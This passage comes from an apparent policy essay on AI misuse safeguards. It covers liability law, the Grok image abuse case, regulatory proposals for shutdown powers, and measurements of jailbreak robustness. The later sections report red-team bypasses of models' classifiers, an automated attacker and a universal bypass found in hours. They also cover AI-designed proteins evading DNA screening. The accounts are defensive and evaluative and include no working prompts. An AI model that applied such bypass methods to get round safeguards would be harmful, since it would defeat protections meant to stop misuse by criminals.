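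| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance doesn't shift dramatically | People will keep misusing existing models even if future ones have strong safeguards |
| Verdict in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The method leads to opposite verdicts on two uses of the same kind of technology, a difference that a single label such as "dangerous model" would hide. Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven studies of misuse and found that six omitted or only partly completed some of the method's steps. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models increased it.

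The paper's judgement that software flaws pose a low risk is now out of date. It rested on the absence of known attacks in early 2024 and the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The 2026 tests of Mythos put that assumption in doubt. An assessor would have to repeat the assessment for each new generation of models, as the paper recommends when capabilities improve.

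Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's defence of Fable, that weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, covers only the fourth step of the method.

### When small steps add up

Models can together add a lot of risk even when each developer can truthfully say that its own adds little. Suppose every new model raises the expected harm by 5% compared with the best model already available. After 20 releases, the expected harm would be about 2.7 times its original level. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so one company's careless release makes the following release look safer.

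A developer deciding whether to release one model is still right to compare it with today's tools, because withholding it won't remove the models that others have already published. But that comparison is wrong for a government deciding how much risk the whole industry may create. A government could instead compare each new model with those available on a fixed date, to measure the total increase in risk since then.

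The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a baseline test at release doesn't show how much harm an open-weight model could cause later. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that users could alter through further training and whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if someone bypassed its safeguards. It therefore proposes that certain changes should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation can warn defenders, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model.

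### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that a single attack with advanced AI could be catastrophic, but doubts that controls on access can prevent one for long. She distinguishes controlling the most advanced models from controlling a fixed level of capability. The best model at any time requires enormous computing power, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to train it. But once a model reaches a given level, the cost of matching it falls quickly, and an attacker who wants to damage a power grid needs only a model that is good enough for the job.

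Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent effort to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would become similarly invasive and still fail.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help hospitals and power companies improve their security, or plan for recovery after a large cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. OpenAI had already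 reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, so she thought this preparation should begin at once.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release for a limited time, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous capabilities will come next. Project Glasswing took the first approach by giving defenders early access to Mythos. On this view, safeguards on a model are also useful mainly because they give defenders time, and they achieve much less if nobody uses it to strengthen the likely targets.

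Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute after Glasswing. They argue that restricting access creates a single barrier, which one advance that makes models cheaper to train could break, and that many separate defences are harder to defeat at once. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download. Defenders used these programs too, often with better access to the software they were checking, and the tools became a normal part of security work.

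### When attackers move first

A criminal can use a new model the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need months to find the money, test an update and install it without interrupting care. When Scientific American reported on Mythos more than a week after the announcement, 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched. Some delay was inevitable so soon after their discovery, but systems remain open to attack until the flaws are patched.

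Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this objection. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take time to change, but they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait. They recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that 15-year-olds took down major shopping and search sites. They say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk again, and that the US government is poor at the coordinated work their approach requires. In their 2024 essay, they also admit that defences outside the model impose "a great cost on the rest of society", while the developer keeps the profits.

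Toner is similarly cautious about her own proposal. If AI advances very fast, society may face several new threats at once, with too little time to prepare for any of them. She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have much less experience controlling machines more capable than themselves.

Adaptation and limits on access can depend on each other. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to such limits, which become harder to maintain as more developers reach the same capability. If a hospital needs 18 months to secure its systems and attackers will have the capability in six, the hospital will be exposed for a year. Delaying the spread by six months would halve that period, but only if the hospital kept working on its defences in the meantime.

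## The view that an easy safeguard makes unguarded release less excusable

While hospitals and power companies are still improving their defences, a developer can sometimes prevent much of the harm cheaply by adding a safeguard to its own product. Some people think such a safeguard makes the guarded product easier to accept and makes selling the product without it harder to excuse.

These two judgements are consistent because they concern different products. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models that can help criminals write malicious software, and one company adds a filter that stops most such requests. The filter lowers the risk of that company's model, which strengthens the case for releasing it. The other model is as dangerous as before, but its maker can no longer argue that the benefits require the harm, since a competitor provides nearly the same benefits with much less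 harm.

This argument applies only if the safeguard works reasonably well and is easy to add. Nobody can fairly blame a developer for leaving out a filter that would have stopped almost no one.

### A reasonable alternative design

American product law contains a detailed version of this idea. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set it out in *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law. A product's design is defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks by adopting a "reasonable alternative design", and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

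The injured person usually has to show what a safer design would have looked like. The court then compares the two designs, considering how likely and how serious the harm was, what the change would have added to the price, and whether the product would still have done its job. A blunt kitchen knife would injure fewer people, but it isn't a reasonable alternative because it doesn't cut. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

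Under the Restatement, warning customers about a danger is not enough if it leaves a significant risk that the seller could reasonably have designed out. In the Massachusetts case *Uloth v. City Tank Corp.* (1978), a man working on a rubbish truck lost his foot in its compacting machinery. The court held that a manufacturer can't escape liability merely by warning of a serious injury that a slight change in design would prevent, since even a worker who knows about a danger may slip or lose concentration.

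Warnings are even less effective against deliberate misuse. The man on the truck did not want to lose his foot, so a warning at least gave him useful information. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack already intends harm, so a warning gives them no reason to stop.

The Restatement also leaves open the possibility that a court may find a product defective, even though no safer version exists, because it is so dangerous and of so little use. Its example is an exploding cigar. A developer therefore can't defend every unguarded release by saying that no good safeguard was available, since it may also have had the option of not selling the product.

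Courts developed these rules mainly for physical goods, so how far they apply to AI is still unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, but did not decide whether the design was defective. When a criminal deliberately misuses a product, the maker can also argue that the criminal alone caused the harm.

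### The cost of leaving a safeguard out

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for deciding when leaving out a precaution is careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving the precaution out is careless if:

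*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion loss, and a $5 million safeguard would remove that chance. The expected loss is $20 million, which is $15 million more than the safeguard costs, so a developer that leaves the safeguard out is careless by Hand's test.

Real safeguards usually remove only part of a risk, so the cost of a safeguard should be compared with how much it reduces the expected loss. The table adds the assumption that the product brings $10 million of benefit.

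| Safeguard | Cost of safeguard | Expected loss | Benefit minus both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | −$10 million |
| Removes all of the risk | $5 million | $0 | +$5 million |
| Removes 60% of the risk | $5 million | $8 million | −$3 million |
| Removes 20% of the risk | $5 million | $16 million | −$11 million |

A safeguard that removes 60% of the risk prevents $12 million of expected loss for $5 million, so leaving it out would be careless. Yet releasing the product with this safeguard would still do more harm than good. The formula shows that the developer should not release the product unguarded, but deciding whether to release it at all requires the comparison with the benefits.

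Hand's test can settle whether to fit a safeguard even when experts disagree about the danger. In this example, a safeguard is worth fitting if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 0.25 percentage points. If one expert puts the original chance at 1% and another at 5%, they disagree greatly about whether to release the product, but they should still agree to fit any safeguard that removes at least half of the risk.

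The formula works less well as an incentive when the possible damage exceeds the company's worth. A developer worth $400 million can't pay for $2 billion of damage. Its own expected loss is at most 1% of $400 million, or $4 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to spend $5 million on the safeguard, even though the public would be $15 million better off. This is a reason to require some safeguards before anyone is hurt.

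### Remove the hazard, then guard it, then warn

The international standard for machine safety, ISO 12100, puts protective measures in an order similar to HSA's ranking of workplace controls. A designer first tries to make the machine inherently safe, then adds guards and other protective devices, and finally tells users about the remaining risk.

If a machine has a moving part that could crush a finger against its frame, the designer might widen the gap so that the part can't trap a finger, or reduce its force so that it can't cause injury. If neither change is practical, the designer can fit a cover and a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the cover. Warning labels and instructions come last, and the designer is not allowed to substitute them for the earlier steps.

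The order reflects how much each safeguard depends on what happens afterwards. A wider gap protects everyone without further effort. A cover protects people as long as it stays in place and its switch works. A label works only if each user reads, understands and follows it every time.

ISO 12100 therefore supports criticising a company that prints a warning when it could have fitted a guard, and equally one that fits a guard when it could have removed the hazard just as easily. Under the standard, safeguards are the second choice, for hazards that are impractical to remove or that can't be removed without ruining the product.

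For an AI developer, the first step includes leaving unneeded weapons knowledge out of a model, the second includes adding classifiers and limiting access, and the third includes writing a rule into the terms of use. A developer with a very cheap filter may be tempted to start at the second step without asking whether the product needs the dangerous capability.

### Grok and sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and some of the photographs showed children. Grok often posted the result publicly, beneath the woman's own picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000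 that appeared to show children.

xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people. In early January, Musk added that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In the terms of ISO 12100, both of these were warnings, and they left users able to make the images.

On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying customers to generate images with Grok in public replies. The following week it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

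The case fits the design-defect argument closely. The harm was foreseeable, since Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had judged in 2024 that image models were already adding considerably to this kind of abuse. Blocking the edits would also have taken little of value from users. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta all refused when Reuters reporters later tried such requests, which suggests a safer design was practical.

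The fix that X announced in January also supports this view, though an American court would limit its use as evidence. Federal rules of evidence bar an injured person from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. If the company disputes that a precaution was feasible, a court may still admit the repair to show that it was.

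The announced safeguard was unreliable. The Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of real people in many of their tests, even when they told it that the subjects had not consented. This weakens any claim that xAI could have prevented every such image. It does much less to excuse the original release, because even a partial block would have spared many victims.

Hand's formula also seems inadequate here. It would let a developer weigh the cost of a filter against the monetary value of the harm, and many people think a company has no right to make that trade when the harm is sexual images of children. They would require the safeguard even if it cost more than any court would award in damages.

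### How safety measures affect the EU ban

The EU responded to this kind of abuse with a ban in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the law prohibits AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented, from 2 December 2026.

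Safety measures help determine what the ban covers. The European Parliament's summary of the agreed text describes a ban on selling AI systems that are made to produce this material or that lack reasonable measures to prevent it. A general image editor may therefore be sold only if it has reasonable protections. An app designed to undress people remains illegal whatever filters its maker adds.

This closely matches the view that a missing safeguard can make a release wrong. The developer of a general tool doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will make a prohibited image with it, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much protection is "reasonable". Their standard should become stricter as better safeguards become available. Releasing a tool with a filter that was adequate in 2026 may look careless a few years later if every competitor has a much better one.

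### Proposals for a legal duty

The EU ban covers a narrow, easily recognised kind of harm. In autumn 2026, several proposals would have required safeguards for the most capable AI models in general. They would have replaced or added to voluntary company frameworks, which let each developer set its own standard.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend further protections by 16 November. The Russian-language *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* describes how the two companies' replies differed. Anthropic's submission of 15 October would give independent evaluators access to developers' strongest models and internal information so that they could check the developers' safety claims. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying their evaluators directly. If an evaluator confirmed a risk of catastrophic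 harm, the state's attorney general could ask a court to suspend the model's release, internal use or further development.

In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI placed more of the duty to act on developers, who would have to build emergency shutdown controls and use them when a threat arose. OpenAI pointed out that no single button could stop every AI system. Depending on the danger, a developer might need to halt training, isolate an agent or cut its access to tools and networks. It also wanted to separate technical evaluations, which would test whether safeguards worked, from annual audits, which would check whether a developer had followed its own rules and the law.

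The two proposals would work better together, because a developer may be unwilling to use even an excellent shutdown control, and a court order achieves little if nobody has built a way to carry it out. California's recommendations in November combined them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they could shut down their models, and that officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. The state legislature would have to approve these powers.

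On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which goes further than his company's submission. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models. If regulators found the risk unacceptable, they could block a model's commercial release, or a company's own training or use of it. Amodei also wants a law against training or deploying models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He argues that voluntary promises are not enough because one company that breaks its promises could endanger the public even if the others keep theirs.

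*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author or sponsoring organisation, takes nuclear and biological safety as its model. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months and state which safeguards each level required. Federal examiners with full access to facilities and models would then work inside the leading companies to check those safeguards. Contractors would have to disclose known risks of AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, and those that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

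| Proposal | Who would check the safeguards | What could happen if they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 15 October | Independent evaluators paid from a state fund | A court could suspend the model at the attorney general's request |
| OpenAI, 20 October | Technical evaluators and separate annual auditors | The developer would have to use its shutdown controls |
| Amodei, 30 November | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Regulators could block release, training or internal use |
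| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the companies | The text gives no explicit power to block a release |

The last proposal is the clearest about who decides how much protection is enough, because the government would set the safeguards for each level of hazard. It is less clear about what would happen if a company failed an examination. Amodei would give regulators the strongest power, but they would need a standard for using it, and a hazard scale like the one in the November framework could provide one.

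Other proposals tie permission to release a model more directly to its safeguards. After the press obtained a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A dangerous capability alone would not be enough, so the bill does not adopt the stricter view.

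A House bill introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. That limit protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an overworked agency didn't finish reviewing it in time.

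None of these plans has to replace lawsuits. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says companies should remain liable for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under product law, complying with most safety regulations already doesn't rule out liability. If it did, a developer would have no legal reason to add a cheap new safeguard until regulators updated their rules.

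### Cost and conflicting rules

Critics object that mandatory safeguards would cost more than their supporters admit, especially if each state wrote its own rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (2026), Londono supports a federal framework that overrides state law, and calls a patchwork of regulation "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A company might have to prove to several regulators, in different ways, that the same safeguard works, which would raise its costs without making the model safer.

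A single national standard would avoid that duplication, but it could be weak. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators to set a strong federal minimum and let states add to it. States could limit duplication under this approach by accepting each other's test results, even if they required different levels of protection.

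A premature rule can also lock in a safeguard that turns out not to work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's existing frontier AI law, says that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law responds by letting companies design their own protections and giving government bodies the power to check whether those protections work. A rule can similarly require a result, such as stopping a given share of attacks in independent tests, without naming the safeguard that must achieve it.

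Pankit Desai, who heads the cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubts that such tests are ready. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, he says Amodei's plan depends on capability thresholds that companies can't yet measure well enough, so regulators could not enforce them. This problem is serious for automatic limits but less so for emergency orders based on evidence about a particular model. It also doesn't excuse a developer that leaves out an easy safeguard against a harm already happening, as with Grok.

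### Open models and small developers

A duty to keep control of a model falls hardest on developers who publish its weights. OpenAI acknowledged in its letter that a developer can't always switch off copies running on other people's computers. A law requiring every developer to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban open release of the models it covered. Supporters of open models could fairly object that the law was presenting a ban as a safeguard.

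OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. A hosting company could then have to shut down an open model on its own machines even if the original developer could not. But a criminal running a private copy would ignore such a duty, so for the gravest hazards the decision to publish the weights would still need its own test. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, accordingly treats the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in the law.

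Small developers may be unable to pay for the audits and staff that a large company can afford. Lawmakers can exempt them by setting a minimum size. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill would cover an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator had also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

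The revenue test protects small businesses, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A powerful model could cause a catastrophe in its first week, before it had earned anything, and a developer might give away an equally dangerous model for free. Hand's formula depends on the chance and size of the harm, and neither is lower because the developer has little money. If the harm could be catastrophic, it would make more sense to help a small developer pay for testing than to exempt it from testing.

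### Rules that suit the largest companies

Desai also suspects the motives of the companies asking for regulation. He argues that leading AI firms face better and cheaper Chinese competitors and want to protect themselves with "barriers which they will define". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open letter, the MisAnthropic Statement, that similarly accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The letter's signatories include people who otherwise disagree sharply about AI, such as Nate Soares, who wants to stop superintelligence, and Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster development.

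A large company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public. Car makers with good brakes might welcome a brake standard that drove out a careless rival, and drivers would still be safer. A rule is more likely to benefit large companies without protecting the public when those companies choose the test, pay the examiners or write requirements that only their products meet. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

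The California report partly answers this objection by proposing that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Anthropic's shared fund would also stop a developer from threatening to take its money elsewhere. These arrangements would make it harder for a company to buy a favourable audit, but incumbents could still influence the standards that auditors apply.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and outside testing but doubts they will have much force without clear consequences. He thinks a determined company could write a report that met the legal requirements and revealed little, and he says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it actually uses. His objection is stronger against rules about paperwork than against rules about performance, because an examiner who can attack the model directly,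 and stop its release if the attack succeeds, depends much less on what the company writes.

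## Do safeguards hold against people who want to defeat them?

A regulator that can block a model for weak safeguards needs a way to test them. Developers and outside testers usually do this by attacking the safeguards. They measure robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate bypasses, as the share of harmful requests that get through or as the amount of skilled work it takes to find a bypass. The two measures can give different results. A filter might block 99.9% of the requests on a fixed list, but an expert might still bypass it within a day by finding requests that aren't on the list.

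Testers also learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one. A universal bypass proves that the safeguard had a weakness, but testers may fail to find one only because they lacked time, skill or luck.

### The tests of Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for bypasses, had produced no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), those hours came from a public competition to attack Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, behind safeguards similar to Fable's. Competitors made about 100,000 attempts and found two bypasses, each of which worked for only one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private competition tested Fable itself, and none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

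2,000 failed attacks support a success rate below 0.15% per attempt with 95% confidence, using the opening example's formula for tests without failures. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests differed from real attacks in that competitors could not automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and the private competition was short. A thousand hours spread across many people are also weak evidence of what one expert team could do in the same time, since each newcomer has to relearn what others have already tried.

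Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful, and let it work on each target for up to 400 turns. It got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Some of the tasks Fable completed may have been fairly harmless. However, Anthropic had trained Fable's classifiers on attacks from its own automated attackers, so the classifiers may do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

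In one test where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build attacks on a browser component, but only after an average of 27 turns. A tester who counts flagged sessions should therefore also check how much useful work the model did before each flag.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic worked with, found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite safeguards very similar to Fable's. Its testers needed five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version. This fits Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would hold up "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Outsiders can check this expectation because it specifies the attacker and the time. But a criminal group or a government could spend months on an attack.

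The UK's AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. It was still trying to defeat the safeguards when Anthropic released Fable, so the company did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed.

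The classifier that Anthropic added after the June directive blocks the bypass in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how hard it would be to find another. Even with a 1% failure rate, an attacker could keep trying until an attempt got through, unless the company noticed the pattern and closed the account. Anthropic says the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. To confirm this, testers would need to judge those answers as well as count the blocks.

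### What the AI Security Institute has found

The AI Security Institute has attacked many companies' safeguards over several years, so its results show how robustness has changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to bypass two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) adds that the time needed to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute still found some kind of bypass in every system it tested.

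The 40-fold improvement does not apply to every harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) said that bypassing one model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He credited the improvement to companies' targeted spending on classifiers and training, not to models becoming more capable. The same product can therefore have excellent protection against biological misuse and poor protection against other crimes.

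In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that produced universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. Automation makes the hours experts need to break a safeguard a less dependable measure of safety, because an attacker may be able to replace scarce skill with computing power. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying this attack on safeguards like Fable's. The lab got some individual answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal bypass.

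OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse in the institute's tests that spring. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the testers found a bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including multi-step tasks. They needed six hours to develop it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The tests also did not measure how many criminals have the skill to develop such a bypass, or how many of those would use it.

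Companies can also decide how much the institute sees. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had no access to Anthropic's September 2026 model before its launch. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic said that government testers had received early safeguards and classifier data, and that it had changed its defences because of their findings. Testers can still find weaknesses after a release, but by then attackers can look for them too.

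The published evidence on that model, Fable 5.1, therefore comes from Anthropic and the outside testers it worked with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers produced one with the help of a weaker AI model, which supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do similarly well without Fable, but it reports no test of this. A fair test would give the same testers the same tasks and time with the weaker model alone, and if they succeeded as often, Fable would have added little.

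### How serious is a bypass?

The dispute over Amazon's report showed that counting bypasses isn't enough, because a bypass might reveal only a fact that anyone can look up, or it might let a criminal run a whole attack. In July 2026, with help from its Glasswing partners, Anthropic drafted a scale that scores a bypass in four ways.

| What to score | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
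| Breadth: how many different tasks it unlocks | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort turns a known bypass into a working attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

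Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they assign level 0. Otherwise, they may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow bypass had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the bypass soon.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find it just before then would have been dangerous if no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. According to Anthropic, the bypass in Amazon's report would also score at or near zero, because weaker models could do the same work.

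The scale would have given officials and the company something clearer to argue about in June. But it has the same weakness as marginal risk, since each new model on the market can lower the score of a bypass in all the others. Adding the scores can also mislead. Suppose a hostile government spends months finding a universal bypass and keeps it secret. The bypass would score low on discoverability, even though the only group that has it may be the one the safeguard was meant to stop. Assessors could raise the level, but only if they knew who had the bypass.

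Someone independent also needs to score the capability gain from a bypass. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. According to Kovacs of the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If so, there was no capability gain. But Anthropic was assessing its own product and had an interest in a low score.

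### Machine guards that workers defeat

Engineers met a similar problem long before AI, though the people who defeated their safeguards usually meant no harm. In 2006 the federation of German statutory accident insurers (HVBG) published a study of guards on metalworking machines, such as covers that stop the machine when someone opens them. The study relied largely on questionnaires, including some answered by workplace safety specialists. The researchers estimated that workers had defeated about 37% of the guards, permanently or some of the time. They also linked about a quarter of accidents on machines to defeated guards.

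The workers' reasons were mostly practical. Guards slowed them down, blocked their view, or made it hard to set up a machine or clear a fault. Some machines had no safe operating mode for these jobs, so a worker who needed to watch a moving part had to defeat the guard. ISO 14119, an international standard for guards of this kind, now requires designers to look for such motives and reduce them.

The 37% is an estimate, and workers have reasons to hide a defeated guard, so the true share could be higher or lower. It also doesn't predict how often people will defeat AI safeguards. A worker stands next to the guard and may be able to disable it with simple tools, while users of a closed model cannot reach the computer that runs its classifiers. Users do have that kind of control when a model's weights are published.

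However, the study shows that a safeguard can fail because it annoys honest people. If a classifier blocks ordinary programming work, a programmer may look for a bypass to finish a task and then share it with colleagues online. A criminal who lacks the skill to find the bypass could then use it. Reducing false positives can therefore make a safeguard more robust as well as more convenient.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

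Screening DNA orders is closer to an AI classifier, because both have to stop people who are trying to hide what they want. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and dangerous germs. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) tested whether AI could help an order evade these checks.

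The researchers used publicly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. They ran the corresponding sequences through four screening programs, which missed many of them. They did not make the proteins, but used software to predict which versions would probably still work. These predictions could be wrong in either direction, so the study measured a weakness in the screening more directly than the danger of an attack.

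Wittmann and colleagues shared the problem confidentially with the screening companies and helped develop fixes before publishing. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the altered versions most likely to keep their harmful function. The roughly 3% they missed is still a large gap for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

The repair was still a success for this approach, because the companies improved their defences before most attackers could learn the details. But it covered only orders placed with companies that screen and had installed the update, so an attacker could order from a company that did neither.

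### When a safeguard fails for everyone

In the opening example, the safeguard cuts expected incidents from 10 a year to 0.1 if each failure affects only one attempt.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone finds and shares a universal bypass at the start of the year, so that the safeguard stops nobody until the year ends. The expected number of incidents becomes:

(0.95 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 10) = 0.595

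This is almost six times the earlier figure. The common failure contributes 0.5 of the 0.595, or 84%, even though it probably won't happen in any given year.

Halving the chance of a common failure would lower the expected number of incidents to about 0.35, whereas making the classifier ten times better at stopping ordinary attempts would lower it only to about 0.51. A developer that reports only the share of requests its classifier blocks therefore leaves out the larger part of the risk.

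The 5% is invented, and a realistic figure would be hard to estimate. An expert team found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but the team was working for the government and reported the bypass to OpenAI. The relevant figure is the chance that people with harmful aims get a working bypass and use it before the developer repairs the safeguard.

### Quick detection and repair

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update the safeguard for every user at once. If a common failure lasts for only a fraction *f* of the year, and attempts arrive at a steady rate, the expected number of incidents is:

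0.1 + (0.05 × *f* × 9.9)

The 9.9 is the difference between the 10 incidents expected in a year without protection and the 0.1 expected with it.

| How long the failure lasts | Expected incidents in a year |
|---|---|
| The whole year | 0.595 |
| 30 days | 0.141 |
| 7 days | 0.109 |
| 1 day | 0.101 |

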